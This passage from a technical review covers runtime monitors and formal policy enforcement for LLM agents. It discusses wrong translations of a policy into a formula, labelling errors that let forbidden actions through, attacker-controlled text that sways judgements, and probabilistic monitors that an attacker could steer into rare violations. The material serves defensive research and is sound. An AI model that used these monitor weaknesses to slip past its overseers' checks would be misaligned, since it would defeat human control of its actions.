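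Other calibration studies can have the same problem. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates a gate separately for different kinds of tool arguments, but its main results come from recorded runs that did not continue after a block.

### A verified monitor for the wrong rule

If the formula is wrong, the monitor enforces the wrong rule even with a perfect judge. Suppose the translator of Anand and colleagues' travel manual writes that business class requires an urgent reason or a lack of economy seats, instead of both. The monitor will let anyone with an urgent reason fly business class, even when economy seats are available, and every proof about the monitor will still be valid.

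*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if everything it permits is intended, and complete if it permits everything intended. The formula with "or" is complete but unsound. No program can check that a formula means exactly what the user intended, because only the user knows that.

Dantas and colleagues report that language models write grammatically valid LTL more than 90% of the time, but that no study has reduced errors of meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Reference answers can be wrong too. In a benchmark for verified code, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found 21 problems whose official specification misinterpreted the description. For access-control rules, *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that two human annotators didn't always agree even on a rule's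 type.

One way to find errors is to translate the formula back into words. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model without access to the original policy does this for each formal rule, and the system compares the result with the original. The system also compares the rules' verdicts on recorded runs with the verdicts a model gives from the policy text, but this check can't detect a mistake in interpreting the policy that the translator and this model share. MENTOR's translation loop has the same weakness, since Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 both to write the formulas and to label the test runs.

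Anand and colleagues measured how much the choice of translator matters. The Qwen3 agent completed 64% of the Operations tasks in all three runs with formulas written by Claude Opus 5, compared with 34% with formulas written by Qwen3.8. In the retail domain, each of the three agents did best with a different translator, but most of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The labelling model, which converts requests and tool results into values for the formulas, mattered even more. If a tool's reply describes a distance of 400 km and the model labels it "at least 500 km", MENTOR allows a flight that the manual forbids. The table shows how many tasks in the Sneaky Sasquatch domain the agents completed in all of three runs:

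| Labelling model | Qwen3 agent | Gemma 4 agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 60% |
| Five open models without this training | 2–7% | 5–9% |

Without a shield, Qwen3 completed at least 33% of these tasks and Gemma 4 at least 23%, even when a task counted only if all five runs succeeded. The shield with bad labels therefore did much worse than no shield, although its formulas and algorithm had not changed. In the retail domain, the choice of labelling model made little difference.

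### Keeping the model's text away from the checks

An attacker who controls some of the text that the agent reads can try to influence every judgement based on that text. A designer can limit this by taking the facts for a rule from somewhere else. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the example of an agent that responds to computer incidents. The model chooses the next action and may add a note, but the monitor never receives the note. Ordinary program code checks whether a person has approved the repair and whether a report contains a secret, and passes the results to the monitor as true-or-false values. The rule is

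(repair → approval within the last 6 steps and a checkpoint within the last 3) ∧ (report → ¬secret)

A checkpoint is a saved state from which the system can be restored. If the model generates a claim that the repair is approved, the claim has no effect because it never reaches the monitor.

Ferrando proves that no forbidden action takes effect if (1) every action passes through the gate, (2) the gate checks actions one at a time against what has actually happened, (3) it rejects every forbidden action, and (4) a rejection always prevents execution. The third condition fails if the program code gives the monitor a wrong value. In one test, a report contained a secret but its "secret" value was false, so the temporal monitor let it through. A second monitor caught it by searching the text for the string "INTERNAL_API_KEY=".

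| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

These sequences were scripted, and a language model chose the actions in only four other runs. The string search is exact, but it misses a secret written in any other form.

The values must also preserve every distinction the rule depends on. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers only if histories that look the same to it always require the same answer. In another test, a person approved a report on incident A, and the agent then tried to report on incident B. The gate blocked the report on B when the events included incident numbers, and allowed it when Ferrando removed them.

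*LEANGUARD* (2026) similarly bases each proposed call on trusted evidence before checking it against policies in Lean. The system is proved to admit only calls that the policy allows, but the proof can't establish that the policy is the right one.

Sometimes the agent has to use untrusted text, for example to find the amount on an invoice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, while a second model reads the data and returns values but can't call tools. An attacker's text then can't determine which tool the agent calls, but it can still supply a false amount or account number. Origin labels like Louck's can prevent that.

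Some systems let yes-or-no values through because they carry little information. This seems risky when that one bit decides whether to pay an invoice. Other systems use a separate policy for each tool. *SPA* (2026) points out that their guarantees then depend on every policy being correct and complete.

### Predicting risk from past runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates how likely a run is to become unsafe. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses a few true-or-false predicates, such as "stove on" and "robot in the kitchen", and each combination of values is one state. The system records runs of the agent and counts how often one state follows another. For example, in 184 cases the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen, and in 31 of those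 the stove was on at the next step, so the estimated probability is 16.8%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, a model checker computes the probability of staying safe from the current state, and the monitor intervenes if that probability is below a threshold θ.

With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is, with high confidence, within a chosen error of the true probability. For an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the driving tests would have needed 185 to 1,016 runs, and the household tests 530 to about 100,000. Each case had only 30 recorded runs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these experiments.

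It also doesn't cover a bad choice of predicates. If the predicates record that the robot is out of the kitchen but not for how long, the monitor gives the same estimate after ten seconds as after nine minutes.

In the household tests, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, the monitor either stopped the run or warned the agent:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
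| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness than stopping at the same threshold, but the agent was free to ignore them.

The driving tests used a conventional driving system in a simulator. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning before a violation. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. Because the alarms at θ = 0.7 didn't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones, only the results at θ = 0.3 are good evidence that the monitor can predict violations.

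A shield blocks an action if the modelled environment could force a violation afterward, however unlikely that is, whereas ProbGuard allows the action if violations were rare enough in the recorded runs. Tolerating rare violations may be reasonable when they are accidental, but an attacker can deliberately cause the rare case. ProbGuard's estimates also describe an uninterrupted agent, so they may no longer apply after a warning. Ray's static scores don't predict what a blocked agent does next for the same reason.
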